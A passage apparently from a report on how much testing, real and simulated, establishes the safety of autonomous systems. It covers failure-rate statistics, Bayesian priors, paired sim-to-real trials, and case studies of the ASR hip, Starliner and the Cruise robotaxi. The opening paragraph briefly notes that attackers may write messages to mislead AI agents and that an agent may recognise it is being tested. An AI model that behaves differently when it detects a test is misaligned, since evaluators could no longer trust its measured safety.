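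AI agents that use software have one advantage over all of these systems, because a tester can give an agent the same email program, database and operating system that it will use at work. That part of the simulated environment can be almost exact. The people are much harder to reproduce. Colleagues give vague instructions and change their minds, and attackers write messages designed to mislead the agent. No known equation describes this behaviour, and a test that uses another AI model to play these people needs its own validation against real users. An agent with broad permissions also has far more possible actions than an insulin pump, and it may recognise that it is in a test, which an insulin controller cannot do.

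A narrower licence would make simulated evidence more useful. An agent that may only match invoices to orders, with a cap on each payment, can take few actions, and a company can compare its simulated results with thousands of past invoices. Nobody has yet listed the situations a simulator would have to reproduce for an agent with free use of a company's computers.

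## How many trials are enough, and how much does a simulated trial count?

After settling which conditions a test must include, a developer has to decide how many trials to run. Basic probability gives an answer for real trials, and simulated trials can then be valued by how many real trials they can replace.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

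p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small.

| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

Kim and colleagues reported that SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which gives a lower limit of about 69% on its success rate. If it had failed on a ninth, that limit would have dropped to 57%.

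When the record includes a failure, the same reasoning gives an interval. Yee and colleagues' robot completed three of four operations on live rabbits. The two-sided 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so four operations are too few to tell whether the robot usually fails or almost always works. A robot with the lower rate would complete three or more of four operations only 2.5% of the time, and one with the higher rate would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

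### Matching a surgeon's record

The rarer the failure, the more trials it takes to show that a robot avoids it. In gallbladder removal, surgeons particularly fear injuring the main bile duct, which they can mistake for the smaller duct they mean to clip. Published rates for keyhole operations vary, but most are a few per thousand, and 0.3% is a reasonable benchmark. To show a rate below 0.3%, a robot would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury. If one injury occurred, it would need about 1,580 operations in total, and if two occurred, about 2,100.

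A good robot could easily fail this test. If its true injury rate were 0.1%, a third of the surgeons' rate, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. It would have a 65% chance of passing a trial of 2,100 operations that allowed up to two injuries. Requiring zero injuries therefore shortens the trial but rejects more robots that are safer than surgeons.

No team will run 1,000 operations on live pigs. Thirty operations without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate just under 10%, more than 30 times the surgeons' injury rate. That may be enough for a first trial in patients if a surgeon is ready to take over, but most of the evidence about rare injuries would have to come from operations on patients.

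### What the calculation assumes

Trials are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the next. Operations at the same hospital share a camera, a calibration and a surgical team, so one badly calibrated camera could cause several failures. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of trials in each group and c is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If ten hospitals each perform 100 operations and c is 0.05, the 1,000 operations carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. But nobody can estimate c from a record without failures, so a developer has to justify a value in some other way or report the result for several values. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a conservative Bayesian approach to the same problem.

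The trials also have to be representative, with easy and hard cases in the proportions the robot will meet in use. A team that starts with slim patients and healthy gallbladders learns the failure rate only for such patients. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no measure of "stress" for converting one site's figure into another's.

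Counting trials also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers usually fix a fault when they find it, and most fixes help, but later fixes help less because the most frequent faults show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command-and-control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Only a further stretch of operation without failures can rule that out, so a strict assessor would start the count again after every retraining.

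Finally, somebody has to recognise each failure and record what kind it was. A bile duct injury, for example, may not be discovered until days after the operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides when a car should abandon its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and some logs record only that it failed. The paper shows that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when trying to use them cautiously. A surgical log that records only "surgeon took over" has the same defect, because it doesn't show whether the robot was about to clip the wrong duct or was just slow.

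These assumptions rarely all hold. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, the calculation is still worth doing because it shows whether a claim would hold up even in the best conditions. Eight trials can't support a claim of 99% reliability under any assumptions about independence, so a critic need not argue about those assumptions.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

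In the best-known use of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers (*Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation, 2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

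That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Other questions take much longer to answer.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for the 100-car fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
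| A death rate lower than human drivers', if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |
| A reported injury rate no higher than human drivers', if no injuries occur | 3.9 million | 2 months |

The distance in the second row is so large because the estimate would need about 96 deaths. The distance in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would rise to 215 billion miles. Safer cars produce fewer failures, so their failure rate is harder to estimate precisely. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before release, and they recommended other test methods, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

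Surgery is a more favourable case than driving, at least for complications as common as bile duct injury, because a robot in supervised use can reach 1,000 operations. Littlewood and Strigini had already named robotic surgery as an application where human performance is "quite failure-prone", so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. For a complication that occurs once in 100,000 operations, surgeons would need 300,000 operations without that complication, and would face the same problem as car makers.

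### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked a question closer to a regulator's: given a clean record, how likely is the system to keep working? They answered it with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. For an observer with no useful prior belief, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t with probability

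t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run for some time without failure, that evidence gives it only an even chance of running as long again. Civil aircraft rules commonly require less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to expect even odds of another billion.

The equivalent formula for separate trials assumes that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand. After n successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m trials will all succeed. By this formula, SRT-H would have a 53% chance of succeeding on all of its next eight gallbladders and an 8% chance on all of its next hundred. These predictions apply only to more dead pig gallbladders under the same conditions.

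An observer can do better with a strong prior belief, but that belief needs its own support. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of support and found each of them limited. For example, a development method that has succeeded on all five earlier projects has about an 86% chance of succeeding on the sixth if nothing else is known about it. Backup systems also help less than they appear to. If a robot picks the wrong duct in 1% of operations and a separate checking program misses 10% of wrong choices, multiplying the two suggests that an error goes uncaught in 0.1% of operations. But the multiplication is valid only if the robot and the checker fail independently, and anatomy unusual enough to make the robot err is likely to make the checker err too.

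Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having proposed one and said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. In their view, this had shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up is faithful and whether the program that scores the results can be trusted.

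### How much a prior belief can save

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, revisited the RAND calculation because people always know something about a car before they put it on the road. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

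With a clean record, the pessimistic case is simple. It places the assessor's confidence θ exactly at the goal, a failure rate of g, and all the remaining doubt just above p, the rate that the test is meant to rule out. After n trials without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers and calculated how many miles without a death would raise confidence that the goal had been met to 95%. The last column below applies the same formula to bile duct injuries, with p at 0.3% and a goal 100 times lower.

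| Starting belief that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Operations without a bile duct injury |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's method) | 275 million | 1,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 1,730 |
| 90% | 69 million | 250 |

A strong and justified prior belief would therefore remove the need for about three-quarters of the trials. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The rabbit robot had one such system, the interlock that blocks the electric current unless the instrument's jaws are closed. No equally simple device can detect whether the jaws are closed on the right duct, so 90% confidence in a duct-clipping robot would be hard to defend today.

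The method also requires many more miles when the cars have caused deaths. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues supposed that the cars had caused 43 deaths. RAND's approach then required about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, whereas theirs required 79 billion, even with the 90% prior.

They treated changes to the system in the same way, so the method also applies to retrained policies. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no less safe, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, B needs about 19 million more, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B needs so many because the assessor's 90% belief in the design goal was about A, and it applies to B only to the extent that the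 assessor believes B is no worse. For a surgical robot, if the old policy had completed 250 clean operations, the new one would need about 70 more at 99% confidence or 620 at 80%. The rabbit robot's retraining changed so much that an assessor would have had little reason for 99% confidence.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo, the driverless-car company, had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is 36 times the RAND minimum, but simulated miles don't count in full because the simulator's failure rate differs from the real one by an unknown amount. Paired trials can measure that difference.

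Suppose a robot attempts 50 cases both in simulation and in reality, and another 1,000 in simulation only. It succeeds in 80% of the 50 real attempts, 92% of the simulated versions of those cases, and 90% of the extra simulated cases. The simulator overstated the success rate by 12 percentage points on the paired cases, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 12 = 78%. This correction removes the simulator's average error, however large, provided the developer draws the paired cases at random from the same population as the others.

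The estimate can be more precise than the 50 real trials alone because the simulator shows whether those 50 cases were unusually easy. Here they were slightly easier than the rest, since the simulated success rate was 92% on them and 90% elsewhere. How far to adjust for this depends on how well simulated outcomes track real ones case by case. Let Y be the real outcome of a case and Z its simulated outcome. With n pairs, N further simulated cases and a weight b on the simulator, the estimate is

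(average Y on pairs) − b × (average Z on pairs − average Z on further cases).

Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer repeated the whole exercise, is

[Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, Z) + b² Var(Z)] / n + b² Var(Z) / N.

Choosing b to make this as small as possible gives b = [N/(N + n)] × Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Z). Putting that back into the expression leaves

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − r² × N/(N + n)],

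where r is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes over the paired cases. The first factor is the variance from the real trials alone, and the bracket is the reduction that simulation buys. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove this result for robot testing. Statisticians know the technique as control variates, and a closely related one as prediction-powered inference.

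Dividing the number of real trials by the bracket gives an equivalent number of real trials. The table starts from 100 pairs.

| Further simulated trials | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 114 | 147 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 129 | 239 | 557 |
| 10,000 | 133 | 273 | 940 |
| Unlimited | 133 | 278 | 1,026 |

The value of a simulated trial therefore depends on r and on how many simulated trials have already been run. At r = 0.8, the first 100 simulated trials are worth almost half a real trial each, the next 900 about a tenth, and the 9,000 after that less than a two-hundredth. At r = 0.5, even unlimited simulation adds the equivalent of at most 33 real trials to the original 100. A developer with a mediocre simulator would gain more by improving it than by running more trials on it.

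### Why some real trials are always necessary

With unlimited simulation, the developer knows the simulator's average result exactly but is still uncertain how far it lies from the real average. Only paired trials, which run the same case in simulation and in reality, reduce that uncertainty. With n pairs, the variance of the estimated real average falls to (1 − r²) × Var(Y)/n, where Y is the real result and r is its correlation with the simulated one. The variance reaches zero only if the simulator predicts every real result perfectly or the number of real trials is also unlimited. Without pairs, the developer can neither correct the simulator's average nor estimate r.

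Even a perfect simulator may have a low r. Suppose a robot has exactly an 80% chance of success on every case, in simulation and in reality, and the outcome depends on tiny disturbances that differ each time. The simulator's average is exactly right, but its result on a given case doesn't help predict the real result on that case, so r is zero. A developer who knew that the simulator was perfect could use its average directly. Without that knowledge, the developer has to run enough real trials to check the average, and the simulated trials don't reduce the number needed.

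Safety claims face their most serious difficulty when the paired sample contains no real failures. Correlation measures whether two quantities vary together, but if every real trial succeeds, the real outcome doesn't vary and the formula for r becomes zero divided by zero. Simulating each of SRT-H's eight successful gallbladder trials would therefore have revealed nothing about r, whatever the simulator predicted. Worse, a careless analysis could take the real outcomes' apparent variance of zero to mean that the failure rate is known exactly.

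Waiting for failures is slow when they are rare. If a robot injures the bile duct in 0.3% of operations, there is a 74% chance that 100 pairs will include no injury. Observing ten injuries would take about 3,300 pairs on average and would still give only a rough estimate of r. By then, the developer would have a usable estimate of the failure rate from the real operations alone.

A simulator that produces too many failures doesn't help either. Suppose it predicts an injury in 10% of cases, including all of the 0.3% in which a real injury would happen. It would be excellent for finding dangerous cases, but most of its predicted injuries would be false alarms, so r could be no higher than about 0.16 and the simulator would reduce the variance by less than 3%.

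When trials produce few or no failures, developers can instead measure something that varies in every trial, such as the distance between the clip and the main bile duct. They can then estimate r from a modest number of pairs, but the result applies to the average distance. Injuries happen at the smallest distances, and a simulator that is accurate for ordinary clips may be wrong about the worst ones. Luo and colleagues say that their own method covers average performance and leaves rare, severe outcomes to other tests.

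### What robot teams have measured

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them on a plate or in a box. They made a 3D model of each of their roughly 120 real objects and added up to 2,100 simulated objects from a public collection. Luo and colleagues tested their own method on driving and on a four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded speed.

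| Task | Pairs | r | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, same policy, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car, distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | None |

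The car's simulator rebuilt recorded drives, so it started from nearly everything that had happened on the real road, and 138 real samples were as informative as 807 would have been without the simulator. The arm's results are probably a better guide to what a surgical team could expect, because a millimetre's difference in grip can decide whether an arm that touches objects succeeds or fails. To get even these correlations, Badithela and colleagues matched the random seeds of real and simulated runs and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

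Dropping one of the arm's four starting positions lowered r from 0.59 to about zero. That position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, and this difference accounted for most of the agreement. The policy mostly succeeded from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the little variation that remained. Developers of a reliable surgical robot would have the same problem, because their robot would also mostly succeed.

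The savings are also smaller than the variance formula suggests. At r = 0.72, with 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the formula gives a saving of nearly half. Badithela and colleagues got about half of that because they used intervals with guaranteed coverage in small samples and gave the simulator full weight instead of the best weight. They argue that the guarantee justifies the smaller saving. When they tested the control-variate method with one simulator standing in for reality, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated trials. This is dangerous in a safety case because running more simulations would make the developer more confident even as the intervals became less reliable. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach as Badithela and colleagues for delicate manipulation, and allots about 90% of the permitted error to the paired trials,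 where most of the uncertainty lies.

Luo and colleagues tried to correct the four-legged robot's simulator by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised r to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would then provide as much evidence as 200. But training the model took another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five.

Most published figures for simulator agreement are much higher than the arm's, but they measure something else. They compare the average scores of several policies, so r is high if policies that do well in simulation also do well in reality.

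- *RoboWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.989 between a learned simulator and a public leaderboard of real results, over eight policies.
- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, against 752 real attempts. For opening and closing things there were fewer real attempts, and the agreement is less certain.
- *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks and four types of policy.

None of these numbers belongs in the variance formula. A simulator could reproduce every policy's average exactly and still be wrong about which cases each policy fails. The correlation r would then be 1 between policies and 0 between trials. Someone who put *RoboWorld*'s 0.989 into the formula would conclude that 100 real trials could count as more than 4,500.

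Correlation between policies has weaknesses even for its proper purpose, choosing the best policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, which is when a developer most needs help choosing. Many teams therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. For each policy, they take the largest real difference in score between it and any policy the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps only the top two, the violations are 10, 10 and 0 points, with a mean of 6.7. Swapping the best and worst instead would raise the mean to 36.7.

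The real results in these comparisons are uncertain too. *PolaRiS* (2025) matched six real scenes with simulated ones and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 runs has a 95% interval from 27% to 73%, so a simulator could look 20 points wrong by chance. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* used 16 to 27 runs for each saved version of a policy, and attributes some of the disagreement between simulation and reality to the small number of runs. Its simulator still tracked the course of training. For one policy that packed a soft toy, success peaked at the same point in simulation and in reality, then fell in both. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared simulation with reality on four tasks and concludes only that a policy with a large lead in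 the simulator is likely to be better in reality as well.

None of these robots worked on living tissue, where pairing would be harder because a team would have to reconstruct each animal's anatomy in the simulator before the robot changed it. If pairing still saved a quarter of the trials, as it did for the arm, 60 paired operations would provide as much evidence as 80 unpaired ones, and the team would need 20 fewer animals.

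## How have gaps between tests and reality been missed?

Paired trials can measure the sim-to-real gap only in the conditions that testers choose. A metal hip, a spacecraft and a driverless car passed their tests and then failed in conditions those tests had left out. Investigators documented all three cases well enough to trace what the tests missed, who noticed and how long noticing took.

### A metal hip tested in one position

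An artificial hip is a ball that turns in a cup. Plastic cups wear out, a particular problem for younger patients, so manufacturers turned to metal balls in metal cups. In theory, a film of fluid keeps two very smooth metal surfaces apart, so they hardly wear. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a metal hip called the ASR in Europe in 2003. One version replaced the whole joint, and a "resurfacing" version capped the patient's own thigh bone.

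*Out of joint*, a BMJ investigation (Cohen, 2011), reports that European rules did not require DePuy to test the ASR on patients first. The company met the European standards for wear simulators, machines that load and turn an artificial joint as walking would.

The tests did not cover badly positioned joints. DePuy executives testified in a 2013 trial that the laboratory had tested the ASR at only one angle of implantation (Claims Journal, 2013). In a patient, the cup may sit too steeply, or the centres of the ball and cup may be slightly out of line. The ball then presses on the cup's rim, a condition called edge loading. The ASR's shallow cup made the problem worse.

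In *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* (2012), Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues measured how much edge loading affects wear. They tested three of another manufacturer's metal hips in each condition.

| Wear, in mm³ per million cycles | 28 mm ball | 36 mm ball |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, cup at 45° | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Steep cup, 65° | 2.65 | 0.37 |
| Centres out of line, cup at 45° | 4.62 | 5.47 |
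| Centres out of line, cup at 65° | 4.44 | 4.14 |

In the standard test, the larger ball wore much less than the smaller one. When the centres of the ball and cup were out of line, the larger ball's wear rose almost sixteenfold, and it no longer wore less than the smaller one. Lawyers for the patient in the 2013 trial argued that DePuy should have tested several angles, but a steeper angle alone made no difference to the larger ball's wear. The angle may have mattered more in the ASR's shallower cup. Even so, a manufacturer could have tested several angles and still missed the worst condition, which was the misaligned centres.

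Australia's joint registry, which collects data from every hospital and surgeon that replaces joints, found the problem. It tracks revisions (operations to repair or replace an implant). According to a Parliament of Australia timeline, the country's regulator approved the resurfacing version in early 2004. The registry's 2006 report mentioned a difference in that version's revision rate that was not yet statistically significant, and the October 2007 report identified the rate as higher than expected. According to Cohen, 5.16% of patients had needed a revision within two years, whereas surgeons expect about 1% a year.

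DePuy attributed the failures to surgical technique and to surgeons still learning the procedure. The registry checked this explanation and found that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. Its director says it warned the company and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in December 2009 and everywhere else in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 people had received one. British data then showed that 12% to 13% of patients needed a revision within five years. The company maintains that it acted at the appropriate time given the information it had.

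The hip was recalled seven years after its launch and almost three years after the registry had flagged it. Earlier detection would have helped, and so would a rule requiring someone to act on the registry's findings.

Fifteen years after the ASR went on sale, the international standards body ISO published a new standard test that specified how to simulate edge loading from a steep cup and from separation of the ball and cup (ISO, 2018). Louise Jennings, one of the researchers on the 2012 wear study, led the work, according to the University of Leeds' *Improved hip testing standard will better predict risk of failure*.

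### A spacecraft tested in segments

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. Boeing had tested the flight software in segments and had not run it from end to end.

The fault lay in the handover from the rocket to the capsule. NASA explains that the capsule copied the time from the rocket's clock before the rocket had set the correct time for launch. After separation, the capsule's software acted as if the mission were at a different point, and the capsule missed the manoeuvres that would have taken it to the station. Testers who start the capsule's segment with the clock already right won't see this fault, however many times they run it.

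The error became apparent in flight soon after separation. This prompted engineers to review the software for the other phases, and they quickly found a second error in the sequence that separates the crew module from the service module. All the ground testing had missed this error too. Engineers corrected it in time for the modules to separate successfully.

A Boeing official later said that more complete testing could have found the clock error, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*. Reviewers told Boeing to run better end-to-end tests, with emulators (software that stands in for hardware) similar enough to the real flight system to expose problems. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that the final list had 80 recommendations, most notably an end-to-end test before each flight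 with as much real flight hardware as possible.

On Starliner's first crewed flight, in 2024, the propulsion system developed faults in orbit. NASA extended the mission, planned for 8 to 14 days, to 93 days and brought the capsule back without its astronauts. The investigation identified hardware failures, cultural issues and gaps in qualification, the testing that shows whether equipment is fit to fly (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). Better software testing after 2019 could not be expected to find thruster faults. Closing one gap gives a developer very little evidence about the others.

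### A robotaxi that pulled over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and charge for rides. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the lane next to a Cruise car and knocked her into its path. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

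In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct a crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and responded by seeking a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stable stop. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the software had not detected that a wheel was slipping. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout.

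The engineering consultants who investigated found no hardware or software failure. The car had worked as designed, in a situation the design did not handle. Cruise staff defended the software's failure to track the pedestrian and called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that other road users will cause emergencies and that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to nearly all of them. Almost five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for her and the other vehicle that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. It could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

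The staff were right that the full sequence was rare, but a tester didn't need to imagine a hit-and-run driver. It would have been enough to test what the car does if its software triggers a pullover while someone is underneath. A test that starts from that position covers all the many ways a person can end up under a car.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Regulators learned of the dragging later. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and that the state's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, lists a software update as the remedy. The update fixes one company's cars but, unlike the new hip standard, doesn't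 give other manufacturers a test to run.

### Causes of the gaps

| Cause | Example | How to look for it before use |
|---|---|---|
| The test left out a condition | A hip whose ball and cup are out of line; a person under the car | Vary the conditions, and start tests from dangerous positions |
| An idealised component stood in for a real one | The rabbit simulator supplied the surgical phase perfectly, and the real phase-recognition software failed | List every stand-in and replace each with the real part |
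| Developers tested parts separately | Starliner's clock | Run the whole system from start to finish |
| The measure did not track harm | Volume of metal worn away; reaching a "minimal risk condition" | Compare the measure with injuries |
| Something changed after the test | The rabbit robot's retrained policy | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |

In hindsight, almost any failure fits in the first row, because the test always lacked something about the real situation. This makes it the least useful row for a reviewer, who would have to guess the missing condition in advance. The second, third and fifth rows require much less imagination. A reviewer who has never thought of a clock error can still ask for a list of the points where one tested segment hands over to another, and ask whether anyone has tested across them.

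The fourth cause, measuring something other than the harm itself, is harder to check because the measurement may be accurate. Wear simulators measure how much metal a joint loses, but patients suffered because their bodies reacted to the debris. Johnson & Johnson's lawyer argued at the 2013 trial that doctors had no consensus on how much cobalt or chromium is harmful. If so, a regulator could not have predicted how many patients would be hurt, even from a perfect measurement of wear. Wear tests also don't assess the bone around an implant, so they could not have predicted the fractures that 4.9% of patients had within two years in DePuy's American trial of the resurfacing hip.

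The Cruise car's goal had a similar weakness. If testers count a run as safe whenever the car pulls over and stops, they will also count a run in which it drags somebody to the side of the road.

One system can have several of these causes. The full-replacement version of the ASR reached the American market through the 510(k) route. That amounts to a change after the test, because the record it relied on came from earlier devices with different designs. In its review of Starliner, NASA also told Boeing to check its code whenever the hardware design changed.

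### How early each means of detection could have worked

| | Metal hip | Starliner's clock | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired trials | Before sale, using worn implants of earlier designs | Before launch, by running the real flight hardware and the emulators through the same sequence | Unlikely, since nobody would have chosen this case |
| Staged exposure | About two years into a trial | On the first uncrewed flight, as happened | On a car with a safety driver, if the situation arose |
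| Registry | Over three years after Australian approval, as happened | Never, with so few flights | Very late, because the event is so rare |
| Incident reports | Late, because few hospitals reported | After the flight | The same night, if passed on in full |

Paired trials could have caught the ASR hip's problem earlier. In 2000, three years before the ASR went on sale, Nevelos and colleagues published a method that compared ceramic hips tested in simulators with ceramic hips removed from patients. Standard tests did not reproduce the stripe of wear on the removed hips, but tests with the centres of the ball and socket out of line did. It was reasonable to doubt that the result would hold for metal hips, but a manufacturer could have checked by running the same test on them.

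Staged exposure would have been slower but didn't depend on anyone suspecting edge loading. A small trial would probably have detected a hip as bad as this one, although the British regulator told Cohen that clinical studies before approval may be too small and short to detect problems. Suppose DePuy had followed 200 patients for two years before selling the ASR. At the normal revision rate of about 1% a year, four would have needed a second operation, and chance alone would have produced eight or more only about 5% of the time. At the rate the Australian registry found, about ten would have needed one, and the trial would have had an 81% chance of reaching eight. If the British five-year rates apply to all 93,000 people who received the ASR, more than 11,000 of them needed a second operation.

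The American trial partly worked. The FDA questioned DePuy about the fractures, and the company withdrew its application in 2009, so the resurfacing version never won approval in the United States. But some American surgeons used it anyway, and the trial did nothing to stop the other version. The Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates* reports that an Australian Senate committee later saw merit in requiring at least two years of clinical evidence before a device goes on the market.

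Staged exposure is less reliable for rare events. The Cruise car waited only a twentieth of a second before starting to move, too briefly for a safety driver to stop it, but the dragging lasted about seven seconds, long enough for a person to brake. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the dragging could have been prevented entirely by either a safety driver or a rule requiring the car to wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. The rule would have been cheaper, and it would have worked even though nobody had foreseen this crash. But a fleet with safety drivers might have run for years without encountering the situation, and the company would then have removed the drivers without learning of the gap.

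Registries have the advantage of recording successes as well as failures. According to *Data Resource Profile*, the Australian registry's software flags any implant whose revision rate is more than twice the median for its class, if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Statisticians then adjust for other factors, such as differences between patients, and an independent panel of surgeons reviews the result. This works because revisions are easy to count. A registry of autonomous operations would need equally clear events, such as bile duct injuries or surgeon takeovers, with the reason recorded for each takeover.

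It would also have to record software versions. An implant's brand name can cover several variants, and the average of the rest can hide a bad one. Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues (2024) call this camouflage in *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*. A bad version could be hidden in the same way if a surgical robot gets a new policy every few months.

Incident reports are quicker when a single event is enough to reveal the cause, as with the robotaxi, but weak when each failure looks like ordinary bad luck. When British registry data showed too many ASR revisions, only two of the 257 British centres that had implanted the hip had reported similar problems to the regulator (MHRA, 2010). In the United States, the FDA received about 400 complaints in two years, according to Orthopedic Design & Technology. To judge from complaint counts whether a device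 is worse than its competitors, someone must also know how many patients received each one and how many of them would have complained.

Reports can also get lost inside a company. Koopman concludes that Cruise's remote contractors seemed to know almost at once that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's crisis team had to work this out for itself early the next morning. The first video the car sent was three seconds long and ended before the dragging.

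No single detection method is enough. Hoogervorst and colleagues compared registry warnings with safety notices, which manufacturers issue when a device needs corrective action. Of 47 knee implants with at least one of these, 26 had both, 12 had only safety notices and nine had only registry warnings. The implants with only safety notices had lower revision rates than those with both, so a registry that counts revisions was less likely to flag them.

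One of the earliest public warnings about the ASR came from Derek McMinn, who had designed a rival hip. In a 2005 debate, he criticised the ASR's shallow cup, the rim inside it and the way it was made, and said that these could increase wear. His obvious interest in saying so made the criticism easy to dismiss, but a simulator could have tested it. Regulators could seek such criticism by inviting a rival engineer to name the conditions under which a robot is most likely to fail, then having the developer test the robot under those conditions.

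### Whether famous failures are typical

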